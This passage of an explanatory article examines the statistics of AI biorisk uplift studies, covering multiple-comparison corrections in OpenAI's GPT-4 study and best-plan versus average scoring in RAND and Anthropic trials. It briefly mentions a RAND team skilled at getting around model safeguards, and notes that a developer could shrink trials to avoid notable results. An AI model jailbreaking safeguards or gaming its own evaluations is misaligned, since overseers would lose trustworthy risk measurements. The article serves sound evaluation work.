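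The harder problem is that a pooled gain would average the effect of giving experts a model that rarely refused with the effect of giving students a model that sometimes did. Nobody makes a decision about that mixture. The study did not test how the standard GPT-4 affects experts, which a company releasing it needs to know, or how an unrestricted model affects students, which a company worried about people getting around its safeguards needs to know.

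The two versions may have differed in more than their refusals. In a small sample of conversations, OpenAI found that the research-only version wrote longer lists and was more likely to cite sources, some of them invented. The size of the difference in refusals is also uncertain. The search for refusal phrases found ten times as many in the students' conversations as in the experts', but when OpenAI used GPT-4 to look for refusals and technical errors, it counted 28 affected responses among students and 17 among experts.

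About half of the students used language models every day, while very few of the experts did. OpenAI found no effect of earlier use on average accuracy, but its groups were too small to rule one out. Reporting the two gains separately at least makes clear which people and which model each gain came from.

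## Correcting for multiple comparisons and the objection to OpenAI's analysis

The dispute over OpenAI's study is mostly about its correction for the number of tests, which footnote C leaves out. How much the correction matters depends on which tests are counted together and what the researchers want to claim.

### Why many tests produce false positives

If a model is useless, a test with an alpha of 0.05 correctly finds nothing 95% of the time. When a researcher runs five such tests and their results are independent, the chance that all five find nothing is 0.95⁵, or about 77%. In the other 23% of studies, at least one test gives a false positive. This 23% is the family-wise error rate, and the family is the set of tests that the researcher counts together. For k independent tests:

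family-wise error rate = 1 − (1 − alpha)^k

If a model provides no uplift and each test uses a 5% significance threshold, the chance of at least one false positive is about 40% for 10 independent tests and 92% for 50. On average, 50 such tests would give 2.5 false positives.

When the same people do every stage, the tests are not independent, so false positives cluster in the same studies. The expected number of false positives stays the same, but fewer studies have any. With five stages whose scores correlate at r = 0.3, the family-wise error rate is about 19%, and at r = 0.8 it is about 12%.

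Drug regulators have the same problem, because a company could measure ten outcomes and seek approval based on only one. *Multiple Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (2022), guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration, puts the chance of at least one false positive at about 22% for ten independent outcomes. This figure assumes a one-sided test of each outcome with an alpha of 0.025, the usual value in drug trials.

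### The Bonferroni correction

The Bonferroni correction divides alpha by the number of tests, so an alpha of 0.05 becomes 0.01 for each of five tests. If the model provides no uplift, five tests at 0.01 produce an average of 5 × 0.01 = 0.05 false positives per study. The family-wise error rate, which is the share of such studies with at least one false positive, cannot exceed this average, because each study in that share contributes at least one false positive. This limit holds whatever the correlation between the tests.

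Some researchers multiply each p-value by the number of tests instead of dividing alpha by that number, and reach the same conclusions. *Dealing with multiple testing* (2020) does this for ten comparisons in a cancer-drug study, where a p-value of 0.350 becomes 3.50. Researchers normally report such a value as 1, since a probability cannot exceed 1.

The correction is conservative, meaning the true family-wise error rate is lower than the target. The table gives this rate for five one-sided tests of a useless model, assuming the scores follow a bell curve.

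| Correlation between stages | Alpha of 0.05 per test | Alpha of 0.01 per test |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 23% | 4.9% |
| 0.3 | 19% | 4.5% |
| 0.8 | 12% | 2.8% |
| 1 | 5% | 1% |

When the tests are independent, the correction holds false positives almost exactly to the rate the researcher was willing to accept. When they are correlated at r = 0.8, it holds false positives to about half that rate, which makes real effects harder to detect than they need to be. At r = 1, the five tests are equivalent to one, and the correction makes that test five times as strict as it should be.

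### How the family changes the threshold

Since OpenAI's divisor is unknown, the families of comparisons below are only possibilities. The table shows how large t must be for a significant result in a one-sided test with 25 people per arm. The last column converts that threshold into points, for scores with a standard deviation of 2.

| Possible family | Tests | Alpha per test | Critical t | Smallest significant gain |
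|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total accuracy in one cohort | 1 | 0.05 | 1.68 | 0.95 points |
| Accuracy at each stage in one cohort | 5 | 0.01 | 2.41 | 1.36 points |
| Accuracy at each stage in both cohorts | 10 | 0.005 | 2.68 | 1.52 points |
| All metrics, stages and cohorts | 50 | 0.001 | 3.27 | 1.85 points |

So the gain needed at a single stage nearly doubles from the smallest family to the largest, even though the participants and their answers are the same.

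In the previous section's invented study, each of the five stages has a t of 1.77, which is significant only if it is the sole test. If r = 0.3, the overall score has a t of 2.67, which is significant alone or in a family of five tests but falls just short of the threshold for ten and well short of the threshold for 50. If r = 0.8, the overall score has a t of 1.93, which is significant only if it is the sole test.

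Footnote C may refer to the experts. If it does, and OpenAI first compared their total accuracy with an alpha corrected for 50 tests, the table implies that t was between 1.68 and 3.27 and the standardised effect size was between 0.47 and 0.92. If OpenAI corrected for only five tests, the upper limit on the effect size was 0.68. An effect of 0.9 would be large, so correcting for 50 tests could have made a substantial gain non-significant.

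### The objection to the correction

Marcus argues that researchers use the Bonferroni correction to guard against fishing expeditions, in which someone makes many comparisons without a hypothesis and reports the one that looks interesting. He says OpenAI's study was different because OpenAI had one obvious question from the start, which was whether access to a language model makes people more accurate. In his view, OpenAI should have combined all the accuracy scores and run a simple t-test, which footnote C implies would have been significant.

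Marcus argues that a needless correction for multiple comparisons led OpenAI to underreport a result that readers should regard as significant. He calls this the opposite of p-hacking, the practice of trying many tests until a weak result comes out significant. He thinks OpenAI probably did this by accident, due to inexperience.

Mainstream guidance supports the principle. The FDA states that a trial with a single primary endpoint, chosen in advance, has no multiple-endpoint problem when researchers judge whether it met its objective. It also accepts endpoints that average several scores for each patient, such as a standard rating scale for schizophrenia. In *Misguided Opposition to Multiplicity Adjustment Remains a Problem*, Frane (2020) defends corrections in general but doubts that any competent statistician would adjust a study's main test for descriptive follow-up tests. Marcus is therefore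 right if total accuracy was the main test and the tests of individual stages were follow-up.

He also makes the weaker point that the correction suits uncorrelated tests. At a moderate correlation of 0.3, five corrected tests have a family-wise error rate of 4.5%, so correlation alone would be little reason to abandon the correction.

Some writers reject such corrections almost entirely. The epidemiologist Rothman (1990), in *No adjustments are needed for multiple comparisons*, argued that the correction reduces false positives but increases false negatives. He added that each test of a true null hypothesis has a 5% chance of a false positive, however many tests the researcher runs. Perneger (1998), in *What's wrong with Bonferroni adjustments*, objected that the meaning of a finding should not depend on how many other tests the researcher ran. In OpenAI's study, for example, a gain in accuracy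 could fail to count as significant simply because the study also measured how long participants took. Perneger preferred that researchers describe which tests they ran and why.

Frane replies that loose standards always make it easier to claim a discovery, and that the proper way to reduce false negatives is to recruit more people. He agrees that researchers have to use some judgement to define a family of tests, but says they also use judgement to set the sample size and alpha, which nobody calls arbitrary. He thinks it is unreasonable either to count every test in a researcher's career or to treat each test as if the others did not exist.

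### Uplift overall, at one stage or at any stage

Much of this disagreement goes away when the researchers state exactly what they are claiming.

Only one test, of the total, is needed to support the claim that GPT-4 improves accuracy overall, so there is nothing to correct. But if the claim is that GPT-4 helps at one or more of the five stages, the researchers should correct for all five, because testing each stage gives a useless model five chances to produce a false positive. Rubin (2024), in *Inconsistent Multiple Testing Corrections*, and Frane agree that the second claim requires a correction, even though Rubin criticizes routine corrections and Frane defends them.

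They disagree on claims about a single stage. Someone whose job is to keep people from acquiring dangerous materials may care only about the acquisition stage. Rubin argues that an alpha of 0.05 is right for that person, because only one test bears on the claim and the other four don't change its chance of being wrong. In *When to adjust alpha during multiple testing* (2021), Rubin wrote that researchers should not worry about "erroneous answers to questions that they are not asking".

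This works for someone who decided to look at acquisition before seeing any results. Most readers of a study see all five stages and focus on whichever is significant, so their chance of being misled is the family-wise error rate. A researcher who finds one stage significant at the Bonferroni-corrected alpha may name that stage, because the correction limits false positives even when some of the effects are real. Perneger and Rubin also maintain that corrected tests support only the joint claim that some difference exists somewhere, but Frane is right to reject this.

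A researcher might also claim that the model helps at every stage. All five tests then have to be significant at 0.05, and again no correction is necessary, because a useless model would have to reach significance by chance on all five. But requiring every test to be significant reduces power. In FDA's example, two independent outcomes with 80% power each have only a 64% chance of both being significant. For five such outcomes, the chance would be about 33%. This matters for safety frameworks that count uplift only if it is material across all the key elements of a threat.

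If OpenAI wanted a tripwire that goes off when the model helps at any stage, correcting for multiple comparisons across the five stages was reasonable. However, the sentence with footnote C is about overall uplift, since it describes the average gains over all stages, and separate tests of each stage are a poor way to assess that.

A test of total accuracy would also have suited the tripwire. If the true average gain over the five stages is above zero, the true gain must be above zero for at least one stage. A significant gain in total accuracy therefore implies uplift at some stage, although it does not identify which one. Uplift at one stage does not guarantee a gain in the total, because harm at other stages can cancel it.

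### Why choosing the total afterwards would be selective

The case for correcting is that OpenAI reported many outcomes and named none of them as primary. Marcus calls total accuracy the obvious test, but that is easier to say after seeing in footnote C that it was significant. Completeness also rose in both cohorts, and by more than accuracy among the students. Someone who wanted a single overall result could have chosen total accuracy or total completeness, for experts or for students.

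A researcher who picks the best of those four totals after seeing the data has up to a 19% chance of a false positive even if the model is useless. The true figure would be somewhat lower, since accuracy and completeness presumably correlate. A Bonferroni correction for four tests raises the critical t from 1.68 to 2.31. The overall score in the invented study would still be significant if r = 0.3, but a result that only just passed at 0.05 would not.

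*p-Hacking Inflates Type I Error Rates in the Error Statistical Approach* (2026) defends the view that the error rate for a single hypothesis stays at alpha, even if the researcher tests other hypotheses without reporting them. This is correct for a reader who would have looked at the experts' total accuracy whatever the result, but it offers little reassurance to a reader who hears about total accuracy because it was significant. OpenAI's footnote does not mention total completeness, so readers cannot tell whether total accuracy was the only significant total, one of several, or the only one OpenAI tested.

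Still, accuracy has a better claim than the other metrics to be the main outcome. OpenAI listed it first, used it to define a concerning score and put it in the headline finding. It is quite likely that OpenAI would have chosen it if someone had asked for one primary outcome in advance. A single test of the experts' total accuracy would then have been legitimate, and the study's main result would have been significant at 0.05. (It might have failed by the standards of drug trials. With a one-sided alpha of 0.025, the critical t is 2.01.)

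So Marcus is right that the main text gives a misleading answer to the question most people had about GPT-4. His stronger claim, that the correction concealed a result readers should accept as significant, depends on a p-value that OpenAI did not publish. A p-value of 0.04 would be weak evidence, and a modest correction for four totals would make it non-significant, whereas a p-value of 0.002 would be fairly strong evidence and would stay significant unless the correction covered a very large family of tests.

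### Coin flips and the unnamed test

Marcus's 1-in-32 coin-flip calculation overstates the evidence because the same experts did all five tasks. If scores on the tasks correlate at r = 0.8, the arm with a useless model would have the higher average on all five nearly 30% of the time.

The same problem affects the colleague's count of nine comparisons out of ten. If the comparisons were independent, a useless model would lead in at least nine of them about 1% of the time. If scores correlate at r = 0.3 within each cohort, that rises to about 5%. The experts and students were different people, so the two cohorts provide separate evidence. The pattern still favours some uplift, but much less strongly than it would if all ten comparisons were independent.

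Marcus complained that OpenAI had not named its test, and the current appendix to OpenAI's paper only partly addresses this. It lists the tests for each task but none for total accuracy, so nobody outside OpenAI can be certain which test OpenAI used for footnote C.

### How others responded

Walsh wrote in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that "without the correction, the results would have been statistically significant", though he did not say whether he agreed with the critics of the correction. His claim is broader than footnote C, which covers only total accuracy. The differences at individual stages may well have been non-significant even at a threshold of 0.05. Walsh also noted that the same differences in score could have been significant with many more participants, which is true whether or not the correction was appropriate.

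Readers who discussed the objection online were divided. One commenter thought OpenAI obviously needed a correction because it had reported dozens of outcomes. The commenter blamed small samples and uncorrected tests for psychology's replication problems, and proposed a power analysis and preregistration as remedies. On another forum, someone who had summarised the study added a note about Marcus's objection after a reader pointed it out.

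OpenAI had already partly conceded this objection in its paper, where it cautioned against relying on statistical significance because the usual methods are designed to limit false positives, while a false negative may be much worse when evaluating a dangerous model. OpenAI nevertheless applied a correction that makes false negatives more common.

### Other methods on the same p-values

Bonferroni is the simplest correction, and several others are less strict. The table below shows which of five stages are significant under each method, given invented one-sided p-values and an overall alpha of 0.05.

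| Stage | p-value | No correction | Bonferroni | Holm | Benjamini-Hochberg | Fixed order, 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.020 | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | 0.006 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 3 | 0.300 | No | No | No | No | No |
| 4 | 0.011 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Not tested |
| 5 | 0.045 | Yes | No | No | No | Not tested |

**Holm's method** sorts the p-values from smallest to largest. The researcher compares the smallest with 0.05/5 = 0.01, the next with 0.05/4 = 0.0125, the next with 0.05/3 = 0.0167, and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its threshold. Here 0.006 and 0.011 pass, and 0.020 fails.

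The thresholds can become looser while the chance of any false positive stays at or below 0.05. Suppose the model has no effect at three of the five stages. The researcher can find at most two real effects before the first false positive, so that false positive must have a p-value below 0.05/3. The chance that at least one of the three stages without an effect has a p-value that low is at most 3 × 0.05/3, or 0.05. The same reasoning works for any number of stages without an effect, however their results are correlated.

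Holm's method never finds fewer effects than Bonferroni, so there is little reason to prefer Bonferroni for a simple family of tests. But Holm's method would not have changed OpenAI's result, because its first step uses the same threshold as Bonferroni, and it stops if no p-value passes that step.

**The Benjamini-Hochberg method** limits the false discovery rate, which is the expected proportion of false positives among significant results. With five tests, the researcher compares the p-values, sorted from smallest to largest, with 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.05. The largest p-value at or below its threshold is significant, and so are all smaller ones. In the example, 0.045 is above its threshold of 0.04, but 0.020 is below 0.03, so three stages are significant.

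If the model is useless at every stage, any significant result is a false positive, so the false discovery rate equals the family-wise error rate. For a tripwire, the method therefore limits false alarms about such a model as well as Bonferroni does, if the tests are independent or positively correlated in a suitable way. It is more lenient when the model does help at some stage, because it then allows some false positives alongside the true ones. MPOG (2025), a hospital research network, suggests that researchers first consider a primary outcome or one global measure, and recommends the method if they still need an adjustment. Frane does not think that controlling the false discovery rate can generally replace controlling the family-wise error rate.

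Corrections can give opposite results when a model helps a little at every stage. In the invented study with a p-value of 0.042 at each of five stages, Bonferroni and Holm find no stage significant. Benjamini-Hochberg finds all five significant because the largest p-value is below 0.05. Hochberg's method, which uses Holm's thresholds but starts with the largest p-value, also finds all five significant. FDA notes that Hochberg's method usually controls the family-wise error rate when outcomes are positively correlated, but does not guarantee it.

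**Testing in a fixed order** requires the researcher to rank the stages beforehand. Each test uses the full 0.05 threshold, and testing stops at the first non-significant result. In the table, stages 1 and 2 pass and stage 3 fails, so stage 4 cannot count as significant despite its p-value of 0.011. If the researcher had put stage 4 first, it would have passed. The FDA gives a more extreme example, in which the first outcome has a p-value of 0.59, so the researcher cannot make any claim about the second, despite its p-value of 0.001.

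The order of the tests could have mattered a great deal for OpenAI's results. If OpenAI had planned to test the experts' total accuracy before the students', the first test would probably have been significant, judging by footnote C. If the students had come first, the procedure might well have stopped at their small gain, without testing the experts.

**A single combined test** covers all five stages at once. Each p-value corresponds to a z-score, the number of standard errors by which the gain is above zero if scores follow a bell curve. The five z-scores in the example are 2.05, 2.51, 0.52, 2.29 and 1.70, which sum to 9.08. If the stages have equal standard deviations, the z-score for their total is 9.08 divided by √(5 + 20r), the same expression as in the variance formula for overall scores. At r = 0.3, the result is 2.74, with a p-value of about 0.003. At r = 0.8, it is 1.98, with a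 p-value of about 0.024. The total is significant in both cases, but the test doesn't show which stages the model helped with, and stage 3 may have had no uplift.

Researchers can also use the correlation in their own data to set a less conservative threshold for testing stages separately. One way is to shuffle the arm labels among participants thousands of times, keeping each person's five scores together, and record the largest of the five t values each time. The 95th percentile of these maximums becomes the critical t. If the scores correlate at r = 0.8, it would be about 2.1, compared with 2.41 under Bonferroni. The FDA warns that such resampling methods usually need large samples and that their assumptions are hard to verify in small ones, which is a concern with 25 people per arm.

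### What preregistration would have settled

Preregistration means recording the analysis plan, with a date, before anyone sees the results. OpenAI's paper does not mention a preregistered plan. One page could have settled most of the dispute by stating:

- whether total accuracy was the primary outcome, and how OpenAI would calculate it
- whether the primary test covered experts, students or both
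- which test and alpha OpenAI would use, and whether the test was one-sided
- which other tests belonged to the same family, and how OpenAI would correct for them

Marcus calls for a follow-up with a larger group of experts and one preregistered test without a Bonferroni correction. Such a study could still test the separate stages. It could test total accuracy first at 0.05 and, only if that result is significant, test the five stages with Holm's method. This keeps the family-wise error rate at 0.05 without reducing the main test's power. With the invented p-values and r = 0.3, the researcher would report uplift overall and in stages 2 and 4.

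Planning the tests does not by itself remove the need for a correction. A researcher who preregisters 50 separate tests and plans to report any that are significant still has 50 chances of a false positive. Frane finds no scientific basis for the common belief that planned tests are exempt. Planning helps because it fixes the family of tests in advance, so nobody can make it larger or smaller to suit the results.

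In drug trials, the usual worry is that a company will search for a significant result. RAPS, a professional society for people who work in drug regulation, quotes an earlier FDA draft warning that the choice of analyses "can be influenced by a desire for success". An AI developer testing its own model for danger may have the opposite incentive, since it would usually prefer to find no uplift. Choosing a very large family after seeing the data could then be as self-serving as dropping the correction would be for a drug company. There is no evidence that OpenAI did this, and its disclosure in footnote C suggests that it didn't. But readers can't check, because the paper gives neither the number of tests in the family nor a record of when OpenAI chose it.

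Security concerns need not prevent preregistration, because researchers can label the tasks as stages 1 to 5 in the plan and describe the scores, tests and thresholds without revealing anything about the biology.

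## Average plan, best plan or share above a cut-off

OpenAI's headline figures and RAND's viability scores are averages. The researchers could also have compared the best plan in each arm, or the share of plans at or above a cut-off.

The average score describes the typical participant, and the share above a cut-off is how often participants write a plan good enough to cause concern. The best plan shows how far the most capable or luckiest participant got. It is the least reliable of the three measures, though it appeals to anyone worried about a single attacker.

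A model can increase the share of high scores without increasing the average. Suppose internet-only scores follow a bell curve with a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 2, so about 7% of people reach 8. If a model adds 1 point to everyone's score, about 16% reach 8. If it instead helps some people and misleads others, so the mean stays at 5 but the standard deviation rises to 3, about 16% again reach 8. A large enough study could detect the first effect by comparing averages, but a study of any size would miss the second that way because the averages are equal.

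### OpenAI's count of high scores

OpenAI used an accuracy score of 8 out of 10 as its main cut-off for concern because it thought it reasonable to worry about nearly complete answers as well as complete ones. For each task, it counted how many people in each arm scored 8 or more. The count was higher with GPT-4 on almost every task, but none of the differences was statistically significant.

The appendix also combines the tasks. OpenAI turned each accuracy score into a 1 if it reached the cut-off and a 0 if it did not, and added up the five results for each participant. It then compared the arms' sums with a t-test and a Mann-Whitney U-test. Two invented participants show how this differs from adding up the scores themselves:

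| Participant | Accuracy scores | Total accuracy | Tasks at 7 or more | Tasks at 8 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| J | 8, 7, 9, 3, 10 | 37 | 4 | 3 |
| K | 7, 7, 7, 7, 7 | 35 | 5 | 0 |

K looks slightly worse than J on total accuracy, better with a cut-off of 7 and far worse with a cut-off of 8.

OpenAI tried several cut-offs. Those at 9 and 10 were uninformative because very few people scored that high on any task except ideation. Cut-offs of 7 and 8 gave similar results. Experts who had GPT-4 got more high scores, but the difference was not significant on any task or on the sum. OpenAI nevertheless described the effect sizes for the sum as "moderately large".

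That description is hard to reconcile with a non-significant result. It may refer to standardised effect sizes, for which 0.5 is conventionally medium and 0.8 large. With 25 people per arm and an alpha of 0.05, an effect of about 0.47 is significant in a one-sided t-test, and about 0.57 in a two-sided one. On that reading, an effect much above 0.5 would have been significant unless OpenAI used a stricter alpha here too. OpenAI does not state in the appendix which alpha or which kind of test it used for the sums.

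### One expert in 25 against four

The most striking difference in this analysis is on the formulation task, where Marcus points out that 4 of the 25 experts with GPT-4 succeeded (16%), compared with 1 of the 25 with only the internet (4%). "Succeeded" here means reaching the cut-off, not completing the task. Marcus reads the difference as experts being four times more likely to succeed with the model, and he finds it shocking that neither OpenAI nor the media mentioned it.

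Fisher's exact test is a common way to compare two such counts. Five experts reached the cut-off in total. If GPT-4 made no difference, random assignment would have put four of those five in the model arm 14.9% of the time and all five 2.5% of the time. The one-sided p-value is the sum of these two probabilities, about 0.17.

OpenAI used Barnard's exact test, which often gives smaller p-values than Fisher's in small studies. Its null hypothesis is that everyone in both arms has the same unknown chance of reaching the cut-off, and it lets the total number of successes vary rather than fixing it at five. For each possible chance from 0 to 100%, the researcher calculates the probability that two arms of 25 would differ by at least as many standard errors as the real ones did. The p-value is the highest of these probabilities. For one success against four, the one-sided p-value is about 0.12,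 reached when the shared chance is about 7%.

Neither p-value is below 0.05, even before correcting for the other tasks. With one success in the internet-only arm, the model arm would have needed six successes to reach significance on either test. An approximate 95% confidence interval for the ratio of success rates runs from 0.5 to 33, so the data are consistent with the model halving the success rate or multiplying it many times.

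The ratio also depends heavily on one person's score. If a second internet-only expert had scored an 8, GPT-4 would have doubled the success rate instead of quadrupling it. Marcus also picked out the formulation task after seeing the results for every task, which makes a large ratio less surprising. The result is a reason to run a bigger study, as he proposes, but weak evidence of a fourfold effect.

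### What a cut-off throws away

Marcus himself calls the cut-off of 8 arbitrary and says that cut-offs are rarely good practice in statistics because they discard information.

Recording only whether each person reached a cut-off can lose a lot of information. In the earlier invented study, a one-sided t-test on the averages has a power of 54% to detect a gain of 1 point. If the internet-only average is 5 and the cut-off is 8, Barnard's test has a power of about 23% and Fisher's test about 14%. Lowering the cut-off to 5, which half the internet-only arm would reach, raises the power of Barnard's test to roughly a third, because more people score close enough to the cut-off for a 1-point gain to bring them up to it.

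Researchers also had difficulty detecting a difference in the 2026 laboratory trial, because so few participants completed the whole workflow. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* reports that success rates on individual tasks were closer to 50%, which made differences easier to detect, but individual tasks are less direct evidence about success from start to finish. Setting an easier cut-off likewise gives researchers more power to detect a change, but that change matters less.

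The average also discards information. A t-test on averages would detect the model that widened the spread of scores without raising the mean only by a false positive, while Barnard's test at a cut-off of 8 would detect it about 23% of the time. It is therefore better to report both the average and the share above a cut-off. OpenAI's *Introducing LifeSciBench* does this for a benchmark of life-science tasks that models do alone. It gives the percentage of tasks on which a model earns at least 70% of the points, and also the average score, because an answer can be useful without meeting every requirement.

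Marcus also objects that nobody knows how a score in the experiment relates to danger outside it, a problem that more participants would not fix. OpenAI's participants worked alone for a few hours, whereas a determined group could work together for months and learn from its mistakes. A plan that scored 6 in the study might be good enough for such a group to build on.

This is a good reason not to be reassured when few people reach 8. But the cut-off could also be too low, since someone with a perfect answer would still have all the laboratory work to do. The objection also weakens the fourfold ratio that alarms Marcus, because that ratio uses the same cut-off.

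### Whether one success is enough

Marcus argues that the typical participant hardly matters in this field, because the consequences would be huge if even one malicious expert got far enough to create a deadly pathogen. This is a good reason to look at high scores, but a single high score is not evidence of uplift, since one expert with only internet access also reached the cut-off in formulation.

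The argument is really about the chance that at least one attacker succeeds. If each of m attackers independently has a chance p of success, that chance is 1 − (1 − p)^m. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the rates in the formulation task were the true chances of success:

| Number of attackers | Internet only (p = 4%) | Internet plus GPT-4 (p = 16%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4% | 16% |
| 5 | 18% | 58% |
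| 50 | 87% | over 99.9% |

With a few attackers, the model would make a large difference to the chance that any of them succeeds. With 50, someone would probably succeed even without the model, though the expected number of successes would still be four times higher with it. Both calculations require a good estimate of p in each arm, which comes from the share of participants above a relevant cut-off, not from the best plan.

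### Why the best plan favours the larger arm

If a model has no effect, two arms of the same size are equally likely to produce the best plan. If one arm has twice as many people, it produces the best plan two times out of three because it has more attempts. The table shows how far the best score is above the mean, on average, when scores follow a bell curve.

| Plans in the arm | Expected best score, in standard deviations above the mean |
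|---|---|
| 4 | 1.03 |
| 8 | 1.42 |
| 12 | 1.63 |
| 25 | 1.97 |
| 50 | 2.25 |

Even if the model is useless, the best plan from an arm of eight would score on average about 0.4 standard deviations higher than the best plan from an arm of four. This advantage is smaller when the arms are closer in size. In the Anthropic trial that Future of Life Institute describes, with eight to ten people per group, the best of ten would be only about 0.1 standard deviations higher than the best of eight.

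Recruiting more people tends to bring an arm's average score closer to the true value, but it also tends to raise the arm's best score. The best score also depends on how graders scored a single plan. If graders sometimes score plans too generously, the top-scoring plan is more likely than the others to have benefited.

RAND's study had exactly this imbalance, with four internet-only teams and eight model-assisted teams in the main comparison. The viability scores that Mouton and colleagues published for each team lead to different conclusions depending on the summary:

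| Summary of viability | Internet only (4 plans) | With a model (8 plans) |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 3.52 | 3.30 |
| Best plan | 4.32 | 5.11 |
| Plans scoring 4 or more | 1 (25%) | 2 (25%) |
| Plans scoring 5 or more | 0 | 1 (12.5%) |
| Plans scoring 7 or more | 0 | 0 |

The models seem to hurt performance slightly when measured by the average plan, help when measured by the best plan, and make no difference when measured by the share above a cut-off of 4 or 7. The study's "satisfactory" range begins at 7, and no team came near that score.

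Most of the model-assisted teams' lead in best-plan score disappears when the arms are the same size. Across all 70 ways to choose four of the eight model-assisted plans, the best of the four scores 4.47 on average, which reduces the lead over the internet-only teams from 0.79 points to 0.15.

Both of the top plans also came from the second scenario, which the adjudicators considered the easiest biologically. The best plan in an arm can thus reflect the task as much as the model. In that scenario, the team with model A scored 5.11, the internet-only team 4.32 and the team with model B 3.24. Model A's team scored slightly lower than the internet-only team on biology (5.50 against 5.75) but led overall because of its higher operational score (4.75 against 3.25).

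An extra team, whose members were skilled at getting around models' safeguards, received the highest score in the study, 5.24. The team had model B and worked on the third scenario, but started and finished later than the others. Only four experts graded its plan, and the plan did not go through the formal adjudication that lowered the other plans' scores by more than 0.50 on average. A similar reduction would have brought the team's score to about 4.7, below the best main team's 5.11. Mouton and colleagues concluded from the chat logs and conversations with the team that its success came mainly from careful reading of the scientific literature, not from the model.

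Walsh writes that this team scored almost double the corresponding teams. That is true compared with the average of the two main teams that had a model in the same scenario, 2.81, but the internet-only team scored 3.57, so the extra team's lead over it was much smaller. Including all three extra teams raises the best model-assisted score from 5.11 to 5.24 but lowers the model-assisted average from 3.30 to 3.18, because the other two extra teams scored only 2.12 and 1.25.

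### The best person and the best attempt

"Best of eight" can mean the best plan from eight people, which depends on differences in skill as well as luck. It can also mean the best of eight attempts by one person or model, which depends only on how much the results vary between attempts.

Suppose scores have a standard deviation of 2 points across people. The standard deviation is 1.6 points for lasting differences in skill and 1.2 for luck on the day (the squares, 2.56 and 1.44, add up to 4). The best score among eight people would average about 2.8 points above the mean. The best of one person's eight attempts would average only 1.7 points above that person's usual score, assuming practice brought no improvement.

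An attacker also has to recognise the best attempt. Someone who writes eight plans and cannot tell which is best gains nothing on average by picking one. Repeated attempts are most useful when success is obvious, as it is in a hacking exercise where the model either finds a hidden piece of text or does not. OpenAI's *GPT-4o* system card reports results of this kind with ten attempts per task. For questions about biological troubleshooting, it instead gives a "consensus" score over ten attempts, which normally means taking the model's most common answer. That needs no knowledge of which answer is right. (GPT-4o is now an old model, and both results are history.)

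For the part of that study with human participants, OpenAI reported pass rates for experts and novices, which are shares above a cut-off. Its earlier GPT-4 study had led with average scores.

### Averages and bests in recent trials

In several results in Anthropic's 2026 system cards, the average and the best result favour different sides of the comparison. In the protocol-writing trial for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic also had the model write five protocols by itself. These averaged 4.0 critical failures, slightly better than the 4.3 averaged by the 12 people who used the model, but the model's best protocol had three and the best participant's had two. The best of 12 attempts would be expected to beat the best of five even if both groups were equally good.

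Anthropic used different summaries in two trials to decide what would count as a notable result. The protocol trial had a threshold for the average participant. In the second trial, ten biologists with PhDs used the model to plan catastrophic scenarios. That result would have been notable if even one plan was both credible and substantially improved by the model, and if the results stood out from those of earlier models. No plan met the first two conditions.

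If one qualifying plan is enough for a notable result, a larger trial is more likely to produce one. If each plan has a 5% chance of qualifying, at least one will qualify in 23% of trials with five plans, 40% with ten and 64% with 20. A developer that wanted to avoid a notable result could therefore run a smaller trial. A result of zero out of ten is also not very reassuring, because the true share of qualifying plans could be as high as 26% (the upper limit of a one-sided 95% confidence interval). In June 2026, Anthropic reported a similar trial of Claude Mythos 5 with five teams of three, and none of the plans was free of critical gaps. The upper limit for zero out of five is 45%.

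A median and a share can lead to different verdicts because they concern different risks. For Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic asked experts to rate the model's help from 0 to 4. It treated a median of 2 or more as a meaningful signal that the model could help people with basic technical training produce known weapons. For the rarer ability to help develop new weapons, it looked for a rating of 4 from at least a third of the experts, with a minimum of three. The median was 2 and nobody gave a 4, so the model met only the first standard. Both summaries are reasonable, since a model can save many experts time without giving any of them a world-leading specialist's insight. However, the ratings were opinions about uplift, not a comparison of plans from two arms.

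Anthropic also compared specialists with generalists on a defensive plant-biology task in which everyone used Claude Mythos 5. Two of the three generalist teams outperformed all three specialist teams, and Anthropic took this as a sign that the model had cancelled out the specialists' advantage. If the two groups were equally good, generalists would take the top two places by chance one time in five. The ranking therefore fits Anthropic's interpretation, but six teams are too few to rule out a sizeable advantage for either group.

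When Anthropic repeated the exercise with Claude Mythos 5.1 in September 2026, the two specialist teams scored slightly higher overall than the three generalist teams. But the strongest generalist team beat one specialist team on every measure and had the highest innovation score. Its win over one specialist team is weak evidence, because on any single measure the best of three generalist teams would beat at least one of two specialist teams 90% of the time if the groups were equally good, and often even if the specialists were better. Graders also could not reliably tell the two groups' submissions apart, which is more useful evidence because it concerns all five teams.

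The choice between average and best makes the clearest difference in a biological design task that models do alone. Anthropic gave each model eight attempts and compared the results with those of 57 people. One attempt by Claude Mythos 5 beat the best human design, but Anthropic's stricter benchmark requires the model's average to beat the best person. Anthropic reported only that the model had passed the easier benchmark, which requires an average above the 75th percentile of the human participants.

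If the model's attempts had been no better than those of the 57 people, the best of its eight would still have beaten all of theirs about 12% of the time. One exceptional attempt is therefore limited evidence that the model is better than people, although it shows what the model can sometimes produce. The stricter benchmark is very demanding because it compares a typical model attempt with the best of 57 human ones.

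Each attempt's design score was itself a maximum, the score of the best design the model proposed. Anthropic has since found that the median design better distinguishes its most recent models. It kept the best design for the benchmarks, for consistency with earlier system cards and with how it evaluated the human participants, but also reported the median.

No summary can make up for having only five or six teams. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1 system card*, an outside assessment of Anthropic's conclusions on chemical and biological risk, encourages the company to scale up its evaluations with human participants. In a larger trial, researchers could estimate the share of high-scoring plans directly and would have less reason to rely on the best one.

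## Analysing all scores in one statistical model

Researchers who test every stage separately need a correction for the number of tests, and those who test only an overall score cannot tell which stages improved. A mixed-effects model gives them both results from one analysis. They fit a single equation to every score from every participant, and it provides estimates of the uplift overall and at each stage. (To avoid confusion with AI models, "mixed model" below always means the statistical kind.)

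### One equation for every score

For a study with several stages and graders, a simple mixed model is:

yᵢⱼₖ = aⱼ + dⱼMᵢ + pᵢ + gₖ + eᵢⱼₖ

- yᵢⱼₖ is the score that grader k gave participant i on stage j.
- aⱼ is the average score on stage j with the internet only, which is lower for harder stages.
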